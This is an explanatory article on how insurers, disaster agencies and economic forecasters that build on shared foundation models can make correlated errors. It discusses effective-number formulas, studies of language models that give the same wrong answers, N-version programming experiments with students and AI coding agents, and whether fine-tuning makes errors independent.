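# Correlated errors when insurers and public agencies build on the same foundation models

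## What it means for separate institutions to be wrong together

Insurers, disaster agencies and economic forecasters increasingly use artificial intelligence to estimate future events. An insurer estimates what a house beside a river will cost it in claims. A disaster agency estimates how far the river will spread and which streets to evacuate. A forecaster at a finance ministry or central bank estimates how a bad flood year will affect output and tax revenue. These institutions can make correlated errors, which means that two or more systems tend to be wrong on the same cases and in the same direction. When that happens, their estimates are not separate, though people tend to treat them that way because the institutions have their own staff, budgets and legal duties.

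The direction of the errors matters as much as their timing. If one insurer prices a district 20% too low and a competitor prices it 20% too high, the market as a whole is roughly right, and somebody will probably notice the gap. If both price it 20% too low, their prices match, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

This is a concern now because many of the new tools are built on a small number of foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The best known are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which read and write text. Training one from scratch costs so much that few companies attempt it. Everyone else adapts an existing one, either by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of specialised examples) or by supplying instructions and documents along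 with each question. So an insurer's tool for reading claims and an agency's tool for summarising flood reports may use the same underlying model.

### The layers that institutions can share

Models can share elements at several levels, and each level can pass on different faults. The lowest level is the training data. Two developers who share no code may still train on much the same web pages and the same river gauge readings. If those readings include no flood above a certain height, both developers' models will tend to treat a higher flood as very unlikely.

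The next layer above the data is the base model, which is the foundation model before anyone adapts it. Two institutions that start from the same base model take on its own gaps as well as those in the data. The layer above that is the vendor tool, a product that a software company builds by adding its own instructions, default settings and reference documents to a base model. Ten insurers that buy the same underwriting assistant share all those choices, and would still share them if the vendor switched base models. Two tools with different names and sellers can also run on the same base model, and the buyer may have no easy way of finding out.

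The outermost layer is the cloud host, the company whose data centres run the model. A fault there usually stops the service but seldom changes where the water line falls on a flood map.

### Being wrong and being offline

Engineers use the term "common-mode failure" when several systems fail in the same way from one shared cause, so that they cannot back each other up. For example, a hospital with two emergency generators can lose both in a single flood if both are in the basement.

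Correlated errors and common-mode failures overlap but are different. Correlation is a pattern that anyone with a record of two systems' mistakes can measure, and common-mode failure is one possible explanation for it. Errors can also be correlated because some cases are hard. An unprecedented storm, for example, can cause two competent teams to make errors even if they share no tools or datasets. Experiments can also leave the cause unclear. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that models missed the same items in the same direction, but could not identify why.

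Correlated errors differ from a simultaneous outage because the systems keep running and their output looks normal. In an outage, the systems stop, everyone knows within minutes, and staff turn to whatever fallback they have.

*The AI Resilience Challenge*, a report published by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen on 23 November 2026, centres on the difference between concentration risk and correlation risk. Concentration risk arises when many institutions depend on one supplier or component whose outage or fault hits them all. Correlation risk arises when systems, even from different suppliers, keep running but make similar wrong decisions. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) repeats the report's example of shared technology, the global IT outage of 2024, when a faulty update to security software disabled about 8.5 million devices. That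 outage was purely a case of concentration risk and had no direct connection with AI.

The usual protection against concentration risk is a second supplier. This works as long as the second supplier runs on different systems, but Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that separate applications may use the same models or cloud infrastructure. A second supplier may not protect against correlation risk, because two models with similar training data can give the same wrong answer while both suppliers are working normally. The two risks also come to light differently. Correlated faults may surface only when complaints, claims or lawsuits accumulate at different companies, according to Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026). A fault in a flood plan might therefore not be found until after a flood.

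The report's evidence is limited. St. Gallen researchers conducted 50 interviews between July and September 2026, 36 with Zurich executives and 14 with outside specialists. Nearly three quarters of the interviews were therefore with people at one insurance company, which has a commercial interest in what is insurable. The joint team then sorted AI risks into four zones by how well they are understood and how far the losses could spread. The zones range from limited errors that existing policies can in principle cover to systemic losses whose size and causes nobody can work out beforehand. The study gives good reasons to look for correlation risk, but the scheme is conceptual. It assigns no probability to any zone, and the study does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost.

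The report is also mostly about insurers as sellers of cover. If one weakness hits many customers at once, the insurer receives simultaneous claims from businesses it had treated as unrelated. An insurer that prices policies with a foundation model also faces the risk that its own estimate of those claims is wrong for the same reason as its customers' decisions.

### How many independent models a group is worth

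Statisticians studied this problem long before language models existed. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number is often remarkably low. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, found that one more expert usually adds very little when that expert's errors correlate with those of the experts already consulted.

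In the simplest case, where every pair of models has the same correlation, the effective number of independent models is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the actual number of models. ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two models, which is 0 when the errors have no linear relation and 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion. If the correlation differs between pairs, ρ is the average over all pairs. N_eff is the number of independent models that would reduce error by the same amount.

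The formula for the effective number of models, N_eff, comes from averaging the models' estimates. If each model's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely it scatters, the average of N independent errors has variance σ²/N, which is why averaging helps. When each pair of errors has a positive correlation ρ, the pairs add to the variance of the average, which becomes (σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ). Setting this equal to σ²/N_eff gives N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), so N models count as N when ρ is 0 and as one when ρ is 1.

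In between, the count falls faster than most people would guess. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, language models that pick the better of two answers. Ten judges at that correlation are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more of the same kind helps little, because the count approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ as N grows, here a little under five. A hundred such judges would be equivalent to about 4.6 independent ones.

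One way to picture ρ is the factor model in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026). Each model has a hidden score on each case, made up of a common part U, which is the same for every model, and a private part ξ, which is the model's own noise:

Z = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ

The model errs when its score Z crosses a threshold. A case on which the shared training data mislead would have an extreme U, and that pushes every model towards the threshold at once. (This ρ describes the hidden scores. The correlation between the resulting right-or-wrong outcomes is smaller, so one should not carry a value from one formula to the other.)

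Separate institutions can lose most of their independence without any foundation model. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams sent forecasts to a hub run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) compared the errors in their forecasts of weekly case numbers from July 2020 to December 2022. Even when the 58 models were sorted into as many as 20 clusters, one cluster held 14 models with an average correlation of 0.86. By the formula, those 14 were worth about 1.15 independent models. Combining the forecasts brought an improvement of 34%, compared with the 97% the paper calculates for unbiased and uncorrelated models.

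The 97% figure overstates how much averaging would reduce the error if the models' errors were independent. It comes from dividing the average absolute error by the number of models, but independence reduces the variance by that factor and the typical size of the error only by its square root. For a few dozen models, the expected reduction would be closer to 80%. The actual reduction still falls far short of that, though part of the gap comes from bias, since most of the models probably tended to err in one direction or the other.

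The formula does not capture constant bias, because correlation measures how errors vary around their own averages. If every model underestimates flood losses by exactly 20% in every district, that bias adds nothing to ρ, and averaging a thousand such models still gives an estimate that is 20% too low.

Hossain and colleagues demonstrated another weakness in a controlled test. They altered the answer key so that a subgroup of judges that shared a habit of favouring an answer for its position on the page would be wrong together more often. The correlation among all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number it implied rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even as the majority verdicts became less reliable. They warn that the effective number summarises lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

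### Three institutions and one river

The formula concerns averages, but a public that depends on several institutions may care more about the chance that they all fail at once, which can behave very differently from the averages.

In this example, a case is one river district in one year. The insurer fails if its price for the district is far too low, the agency fails if its flood plan leaves out streets that flood, and the forecaster fails if its economic forecast misses the damage. Suppose each fails in about 5% of cases. All the numbers in this example were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real institution.

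If the failures are independent, the chance that all three coincide is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000 cases.

If the three tools share a base model, they may also share a flaw, such as underrating floods on slopes that a wildfire has stripped bare. In this example, the flaw affects 1% of cases and causes all three institutions to fail in each of them. In the remaining 99%, each institution fails independently 4% of the time. Any one institution's failure rate is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04, or 4.96%, which is nearly the same as before. But the probability that all three fail together is now 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04³, or slightly over 1%, which is about eighty times what it was.

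| Outcome in 10,000 cases (rounded) | Independent failures | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| No institution fails | 8,574 | 8,759 |
| Exactly one fails | 1,354 | 1,095 |
| Exactly two fail | 71 | 46 |
| All three fail | 1 | 101 |

No institution could tell from its own records which column described it, because its error rate is about 5% in both. The district as a whole even has slightly fewer bad years in the right-hand column. Someone would have to compare the three sets of mistakes case by case to see the problem.

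The effective-number formula also does little to reveal the danger. The correlation between any two institutions' failures in the right-hand column is about 0.19, so the three are worth about 2.2 independent ones. This seemingly small loss of 0.8 of an institution goes with an eightyfold rise in the chance that all three fail together, which is the outcome that matters most. Even if the shared cause struck once in 1,000 cases instead of once in 100, and each institution otherwise failed 4.9% of the time, all three would still fail together in about one case in 900.

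### Why it matters that the institutions differ

If three insurers make the same mistake, the harm begins in the insurance market, where one pricing error can affect many premiums. A mistake shared by an insurer, a disaster agency and a forecaster also weakens the check that each normally provides on the others. Normally, if an insurer charges a high premium in a district that the agency's map shows as dry, a resident, journalist or planner has reason to ask which is wrong. Similarly, a forecast that assumes a quiet year looks odd when an insurer is pulling out of the coast.

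These checks work partly because the institutions have different reasons to err. An insurer loses customers if it prices too high and money if it prices too low. An agency is blamed more for a missed evacuation than for a needless one. A finance ministry may prefer a forecast that makes the budget balance. These pressures push the estimates in different directions, and the disagreement prompts an inquiry. A shared error removes the disagreement and makes the three matching estimates look like confirmation. Hossain and colleagues measured this false confirmation among their AI judges. One set of answers came out significantly better in 79% of test panels when they counted every vote as separate evidence, but in 52% when they counted each question once.

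Public bodies also help cover losses that are too large for insurers. According to Cueto, the Zurich and St. Gallen report suggests that especially large systemic losses may need joint public and private schemes like those for natural catastrophes and terrorism. If a government sizes its contribution using a forecast that underestimates losses in the same way as the insurers' forecasts, it will set aside too little and discover the shortfall at the same time as they do.

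Insurers and public agencies were never fully independent checks on each other. Insurers consult official flood maps, both use the same river gauges, and forecasters use figures from both sectors. A shared foundation model adds to this existing correlation, so the useful thing to measure is how much it adds.

Sharing a model can also make every institution more accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models on legal questions, reports that the best single model beat a majority vote of all 15, so it is not obvious that an institution should give up accuracy for variety. Suppose a shared model cut each institution's failure rate in the river example from 5% to 2%, with every remaining failure common to all three. Judging by its own record, each institution would be right to adopt the model, but all three would then fail together in one of every 50 cases.

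## Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Buying from a different developer makes an institution's errors more independent of other institutions' errors only if the developers' models make different mistakes. They may not, because developers train on overlapping data and measure their progress on the same public tests.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make the same mistakes, using existing answers from two leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by their scores on a fixed set of questions. One, run by the company Hugging Face, supplied 349 models, mostly ones that anyone can download, and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford University's HELM, supplied 71 models from 15 companies and 14,042 questions. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

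For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions both had missed. HELM's questions have four options, so two models guessing at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. The actual models matched 60% of the time. Most questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard have ten options, which puts chance at about 13%, but the models matched 42% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM matched more often than chance.

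Some of the matches are easy to explain. Two of Meta's Llama models picked the same wrong answer 97% of the time, and one appears to be a version of the other that can also read images. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two. A buyer who paid for both models to check one against the other would almost never have seen them disagree on a question both got wrong.

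The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. Suppose two models each miss 20% of questions. If their misses are independent, both miss 4% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 2.4%. If they always miss the same questions, they give the same wrong answer on 12%. Both cases are consistent with the 60% figure, so one can't use it in the formula for the effective number of independent models.

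### Which pairs of models are most alike

Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair of models changes the pair's agreement when the other characteristics stay fixed. The last row of this table is the sum of their coefficients for a pair in which both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| Effect on agreement when both are wrong | Hugging Face | HELM |
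|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

Models agree more when they share a company or an architecture. They also agree more when they are more accurate, even if they come from different companies. On HELM, which includes most of the big commercial models, accuracy has about six times the effect of a shared company. A buyer who picks the best model from each of two companies should therefore expect the models' mistakes to overlap more than those of two mediocre models.

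The HELM result needs some caution because many developers of the models it covers do not disclose their architectures. If the most accurate models also share undisclosed components, the regression will include the effect of those components in its estimate for accuracy. On Hugging Face, where the architecture is public, accuracy has a smaller effect.

A third test was closer to the kind of judgement an institution would give a model. Twenty models scored 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions for how well they matched, and the researchers rated 450 of those pairs themselves. They treated the difference between a model's score and the human rating as the model's error. The errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, 20 models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure is probably higher than 1.5, because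 any mistake in a human rating adds the same amount to all 20 models' measured errors and makes the models look more alike than they are.

In a job market simulated with the same scores, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Random choice is a harsh standard, though, because some of those applicants were a poor fit for the job. In a fuller version of the market, where each firm could hire one person, firms did best at finding the strongest applicants when they all used the newest models. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

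Similarity also makes it less reliable to have one model check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested nine judges on 39 models and found that every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after adjusting for differences in accuracy. An agency that has a second model review the first model's flood summaries will tend to miss the errors both models make.

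### How much agreement is too much

Two models that are both right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing in common. To call their agreement excessive, one needs a null model, the statistical picture of independence against which to judge it. Kim and colleagues used random guessing among the wrong options. Goel and colleagues built a measure that also takes in the questions the models got right:

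κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement comes from the two accuracies. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, it is 0.8 × 0.8 for both being right, plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 for both picking the same wrong option, or about 65%. If the models agree on 80% of questions, κ is (0.80 − 0.65) / 0.35, or roughly 0.42. A κ of zero means no more agreement than two independent models of that accuracy would show. (The full measure uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, but the logic is the same.)

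Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models, again from 2024 or earlier. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, which agrees with the regression by Kim and colleagues.

A comparison in the same paper suggests that the later stages of training matter more than the architecture. The κ between a Falcon3 model and a Llama model of similar size and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.17 after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a raw language model to follow requests. Goel and colleagues suspect this is because developers use similar instruction data. The comparison covers only a handful of models, though the larger set of 130 also showed a steeper trend among instruction-tuned models.

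Both null models treat all questions as equally hard, so they can make language models look similar merely because some questions are easier than others. Suppose two language models each answer 80% of questions correctly. Both always get the easier half right, and each gets 60% of the harder half right, independently of the other. They will agree on about 71% of all questions, against the expected 65%, which gives a κ of 0.15.

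Goel and colleagues tested whether question difficulty explains why similarity between models rises with accuracy. They sorted the questions by how many models got them right and found about the same similarity at every level, with a slight rise for the hardest. They concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend. But they averaged over strong and weak models, so the test doesn't directly show that similarity still rises with accuracy among questions of equal difficulty.

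### Adding difficulty to the null model

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) included difficulty in the null model and got a very different result. The paper is about algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or nearly identical ones. Two of the three have also worked on the other side of this question. Garg co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan co-wrote an early theoretical paper on monoculture.

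They borrowed item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, from the full table of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

P(correct) = Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i)

Here θ_j is the model's ability, and d_i is the question's difficulty setting, which is higher for easier questions. The factor a_i measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A model of average ability (θ = 0) has a 93% chance of answering correctly when d = 1.5 and a 7% chance when d = −1.5. Under the null model, two such models should both miss the harder question about 87% of the time, so joint misses at that rate do not count as excess.

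For every answer, Jo and colleagues subtracted the predicted probability of a correct answer from the actual result, which is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. They then measured how strongly these differences were correlated for each pair of models. They used the same two leaderboards, with 72 models from HELM and 451 from Hugging Face, so both sides of the dispute studied roughly the same generation of models.

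With difficulty held constant, the correlations were slightly higher than under the earlier null models. Most of the excess disappeared when difficulty could vary, and some pairs of models went from strongly positive to slightly negative correlations.

One detail of the method matters for reading this result. Jo and colleagues gave every answer option its own difficulty, so that HELM's 14,042 questions became 56,168 items. If nearly every model falls for the same tempting wrong option, the null model records a hard option and finds nothing left to explain. The models still all chose it. (A version with one difficulty per question gave similar results.)

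### Why a uniform set of models looks independent

Jo and colleagues had no outside measure of difficulty, so they estimated it from the answers of the models they were testing. Their other experiment showed that this affects which correlations appear. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the excess correlation looked like noise. The correlations among OpenAI's models emerged as they added models from other companies.

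The researchers repeated the exercise with simpler programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty programs of one type, the random forest, seemed unrelated when the data included no other programs. Their similarity appeared after the researchers added other types and a set of artificial models that answered independently.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the data consist of one language model copied ten times. The copies are either all right or all wrong on each question. The fitted null model will therefore classify each question as very easy or very hard, predict every answer almost perfectly, and leave no residual correlation. We could tell that the errors came from the copies rather than the questions only if the data included a different language model that does well where the copies fail.

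Jo and colleagues also proved that statistics alone cannot solve this problem, because for any pattern of agreement, some null model is rich enough to explain all of it as independent. In their data, the leftover correlation fell towards zero as they raised the number of ability dimensions to 64. They advise researchers to decide on substantive grounds which similarities the null model should explain, to try several reasonable null models, and to look for the cause when the results differ.

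Following their own advice, Jo and colleagues reached different conclusions for the two leaderboards. The HELM models varied along a single dimension that tracked overall accuracy. That is consistent with independence, but also with a set of models too similar to reveal their shared faults, and they left the question open. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that corresponded to who had built them and from what, rather than to strength in particular subjects. The researchers concluded that some monoculture there is real.

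Other ways of setting the baseline also find similarity. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) uses people as the baseline and finds that the models agree with each other but not with human readers. The difficulty with that baseline, as Jo and colleagues note, is that someone has to decide which people to include. Gorecki and Hardt, in *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), tested 50 language models and found that they are alike, but that changing the wording of the prompt produces some variety.

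Models from different companies do often give the same wrong answers, but it is still unclear how much of this overlap comes from the models and how much from the questions.

### Independent programmers and hard inputs

In the 1980s, software engineers argued over whether separately written programs make the same mistakes. They hoped to make critical programs safer through N-version programming, in which different teams write N programs from one specification and the computer uses the majority output. If each program rarely fails and the failures are independent, the majority will almost never be wrong.

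Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why independent work does not guarantee independent failures. They imagined a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of them whose program would fail on it. (This θ has nothing to do with the ability score in item response theory.) Two programmers picked at random have never met, so on that one input both programs fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

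P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much inputs differ in difficulty, and it can't be negative. Two programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard, apart from inputs that never occur in practice.

The earlier river example can show the size of the effect. Suppose that different developers built flood tools with no shared code or base model, and that the tools are used both in districts with ordinary slopes and in districts where a wildfire has burned the slopes bare. The numbers are again invented, with the same 5% failure rate.

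| Kind of district | Share of cases | One tool fails | Two fail together | Three fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary slope | 90% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Burned slope | 10% | 41% | 16.8% | 6.9% |
| All cases | 100% | 5% | 1.69% | 0.69% |
| Independence at 5% | | 5% | 0.25% | 0.0125% |

Three tools that share nothing fail together in about one case in 145, whereas multiplying their overall failure rates gives one in 8,000. Their failures are independent within each kind of district, so an analyst who adjusted for difficulty, as Jo and colleagues did, would find no excess correlation, even though a district where all three tools failed would still flood.

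With majority voting among three tools, the result is wrong in about 3.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% if their errors were independent. If the tools failed on more than half of burned slopes, voting would make the results there worse, because the majority would usually be wrong.

The example also suggests why more accurate models can have more correlated failures. Suppose developers eliminate all the failures on ordinary slopes and make no progress on burned ones. Each tool's failure rate drops from 5% to 4.1%, and the correlation between two tools' failures rises from 0.30 to 0.38, but the number of joint failures hardly changes. A rising correlation among better models therefore does not prove that the danger of joint failure is growing. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in ordinary debugging, which makes each program more reliable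 but may leave the programs less diverse.

### Two experiments with the same specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system that decided from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

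Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, about 127 such tests would have been expected, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Programs from the two universities had faults in common, so similar teaching at one of them can't be the explanation. The student with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as the others.

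About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but on a computer with limited precision they can give different results in borderline cases. Other students checked whether three points lie on a line but forgot one of the two arrangements in which they do. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, or that common faults may be the ones that survive testing. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had already debugged.

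Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports an experiment that gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which are language models set up to write and test software. It is one of the few studies to measure joint failure in recent commercial models. It covers OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 5.4, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6, and Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, along with open models such as Qwen 3.5. These models are about a generation newer than those in the leaderboard studies, though the developers have since released successors. Of 69 attempts in three programming languages, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

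| | Students (Knight and Leveson) | Coding agents (Ron and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program, in a million tests | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 127 | about 115 |

The expected figure for the agents is high mainly because the worst program failed so often that others failed along with it by chance. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 joint failures, compared with about three expected if they had failed independently.

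Among programs that failed at least one test, changing the vendor made little difference to which tests they failed. Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of these programs from different agents, and 87 pairs (55%) failed exactly the same tests. For pairs from the same agent, the share was 65%. Most of the failures came from two conditions that check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

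The students in the 1980s also made geometry mistakes, and they had no training data in common with a language model. This supports the view that parts of the problem are inherently hard. The evidence isn't conclusive, because language models learn from code that people wrote and may have picked up human mistakes from it.

In a study by Ron and colleagues, voting among programs removed the errors peculiar to one program but left the common ones almost untouched. They regard their results as good news for N-version programming. When they let every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. But the single worst program accounts for more than half of the 387, and without it that average is about 173. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419.

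One result does support choosing suppliers carefully. None of the programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry tests failed in the main test. The circle problem was therefore hard for many models but not all, and a buyer who happened to pick Codex would have avoided it. The buyer could not have identified Codex as the better choice from the entry tests alone, since all 48 programs had passed them.

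### The size of a loss and the choice of a remedy

Knight and Leveson remarked that, for someone running the programs, "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". The same is true for an insurer working out how much it could lose in one bad year, or a government deciding how much to set aside. Both need to know how often the estimates fail together, and by how much. An analysis that first removes the effect of difficulty will give them too low a number. The plain count of joint failures is the right measure for this purpose, and they can use it without settling the dispute between Jo and colleagues and the earlier studies.

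The right remedy depends on how this dispute is resolved. In the earlier version of the river example, three institutions shared a flawed base model and all failed together in about 1% of cases. If two of them moved to models without the flaw, joint failures would drop back to about one in 8,000. In the version with burned slopes, the institutions already have different suppliers and still fail together in 0.69% of cases, so replacing one supplier with another of the same kind would cost money without reducing joint failures.

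An institution can learn something about its exposure to shared errors by running several models on past cases and comparing their mistakes. If only models with a common base fail on a case, a different supplier is worth considering. If all the models fail, the case may have been unpredictable, or they may all have learned from records that leave it out. Comparing more language models won't show which explanation is right, just as comparing the ten copies in the earlier illustration could not reveal their shared error. The institution would need to compare the models with something that did not learn from the same material, such as a physical simulation or a specialist who has seen burned slopes flood.

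Ron and colleagues cite later work by Littlewood and Miller, who argued that redundant systems may be more dependable if they are developed by different methods. Ron and colleagues conclude that changing the agent, model or programming language does not amount to a different method. Eckhardt and Lee's mathematics can be extended to two methods. The chance that both fail is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance between how difficult a case is for one method and how difficult it is for the other. This covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both methods, and can be zero or negative when they are not.

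Suppose a team of field hydrologists is wrong in 5% of districts, at the same rate on burned slopes as elsewhere. Overall, the team is as accurate as the flood tools in the table. The team and one of those tools would both be wrong in 0.25% of districts, compared with 1.69% for two tools.

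## Does tailoring a shared model make its errors independent?

Institutions usually tailor a foundation model, by giving it their own instructions and documents or by fine-tuning it on their own records. The resulting tools look so different that people may assume they make different mistakes.

### What each kind of tailoring can change

| Step | What it changes | Errors it can correct | Errors it tends to leave |
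|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The instructions that go with each question | Misread terms, wrong units, wrong format | Missing facts, faulty reasoning |
| Retrieval | The documents the model reads before it answers | Missing or outdated facts | Misreadings of the documents, and mistakes in them |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all of the model's weights, the numbers that training sets | Errors on cases that the new examples cover well | Errors on cases that are rare or absent in the new examples |

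Of the ways to tailor a model, retrieval probably helps most with factual errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper concludes that improvement has to come from better models or from tying answers to source documents, not from having models vote. But two institutions that retrieve the same official flood map will share any mistake in it, and both still depend on the base model to read the map correctly.

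Fine-tuning changes the model itself, but a few examples may not override what the base model has already learned. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this with metaphors in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples, plus 30 that showed how to lay out a metaphor. None of the 30 dealt with the five subjects they later asked the model about, yet for four of the five it clearly favoured one metaphor, such as time as a river.

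They then added a single example for each subject. The example's comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers when it was already the most common one, but in only 1% to 12% when it had been the sixth most common. An example that compared time to a sandwich did not take hold until they repeated it five to seven times.

The result for metaphors may not apply to flood estimates. If it does, one burned-slope flood among an insurer's past claims would do little to correct a model that underestimates such floods, though a larger number might.

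### The component-sharing hypothesis

The question of whether tailored systems inherit the same errors goes back to Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*. They proposed the component-sharing hypothesis: if decision-makers build their systems from the same components, such as training data or a base model, the systems will more often fail the same people. Their main example was a job applicant whom every employer's software rejects. They measured the effect as a ratio:

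H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

H is 1 when joint failures are as common as independence predicts. In the earlier river example with a flaw in the shared base model, H is a little over 80.

They first tested shared data, using German credit records and US census records. They trained several models on different tasks, either using the same people's records for every model or giving each model its own random draw from the same source. Sharing the records generally raised H, though not in every run, and the gap closed as the datasets grew. As in the river example, the error rates were almost identical in the two versions.

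Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of sharing a foundation model by training models to detect earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some models started from CLIP, a foundation model trained on a huge collection of captioned images, and others learned from the celebrity photographs alone. The models trained from scratch had the higher H, although the hypothesis predicted more joint failures among the CLIP models. The researchers suspect that the models trained from scratch picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's broader training protected the others from doing so.

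Among the CLIP models, the depth of the tailoring mattered. H was higher when the researchers left CLIP unchanged and trained only a final layer on top than when they fine-tuned the whole model. They found the same with RoBERTa, a language model, but there a method that leaves 99.92% of the parameters unchanged did about as well as full fine-tuning. The number of altered parameters is therefore a poor guide to how many errors have changed. (The language test compared failure rates for groups, because its four tasks used entirely different texts.)

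These models are small by today's standards, but the comparison with training from scratch is still relevant to insurers. An insurer that avoids foundation models may train a small model on the same public flood records as its competitors, which could make its errors more like theirs.

### Models fine-tuned from one base

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) studied this question in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*. Two of them work at the reinsurer Munich Re and the third at the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler. They fine-tuned eight image models on each of four image datasets, with 2,000 training images and 500 test images per dataset. They also fine-tuned eight language models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on each of four text datasets, with 300 training examples per category and as many for testing.

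For each dataset this gave eight average error rates, one per base model. Li and colleagues then measured whether the error rates on different datasets rose and fell together as the base model changed. They did for images, where tools built on the VGG models made fewer errors than tools built on the ResNet models on every dataset. For text, error rates on two financial sentiment datasets and one emotion dataset rose and fell together, while error rates for sorting news by topic followed a different pattern. The paper shows the correlations as shaded grids without printed values, and each is calculated from only eight points.

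The paper concludes that the combined risks are substantial, but this test shows only that a weak base model tends to produce weak tools for several tasks. It does not show that the tools fail on the same cases, because the tasks have no cases in common. Suppose a change of base model raises a claims tool's error rate from 5% to 10% and a flood-report tool's from 4% to 8%. The two rates rise together no matter which claims and reports the tools get wrong.

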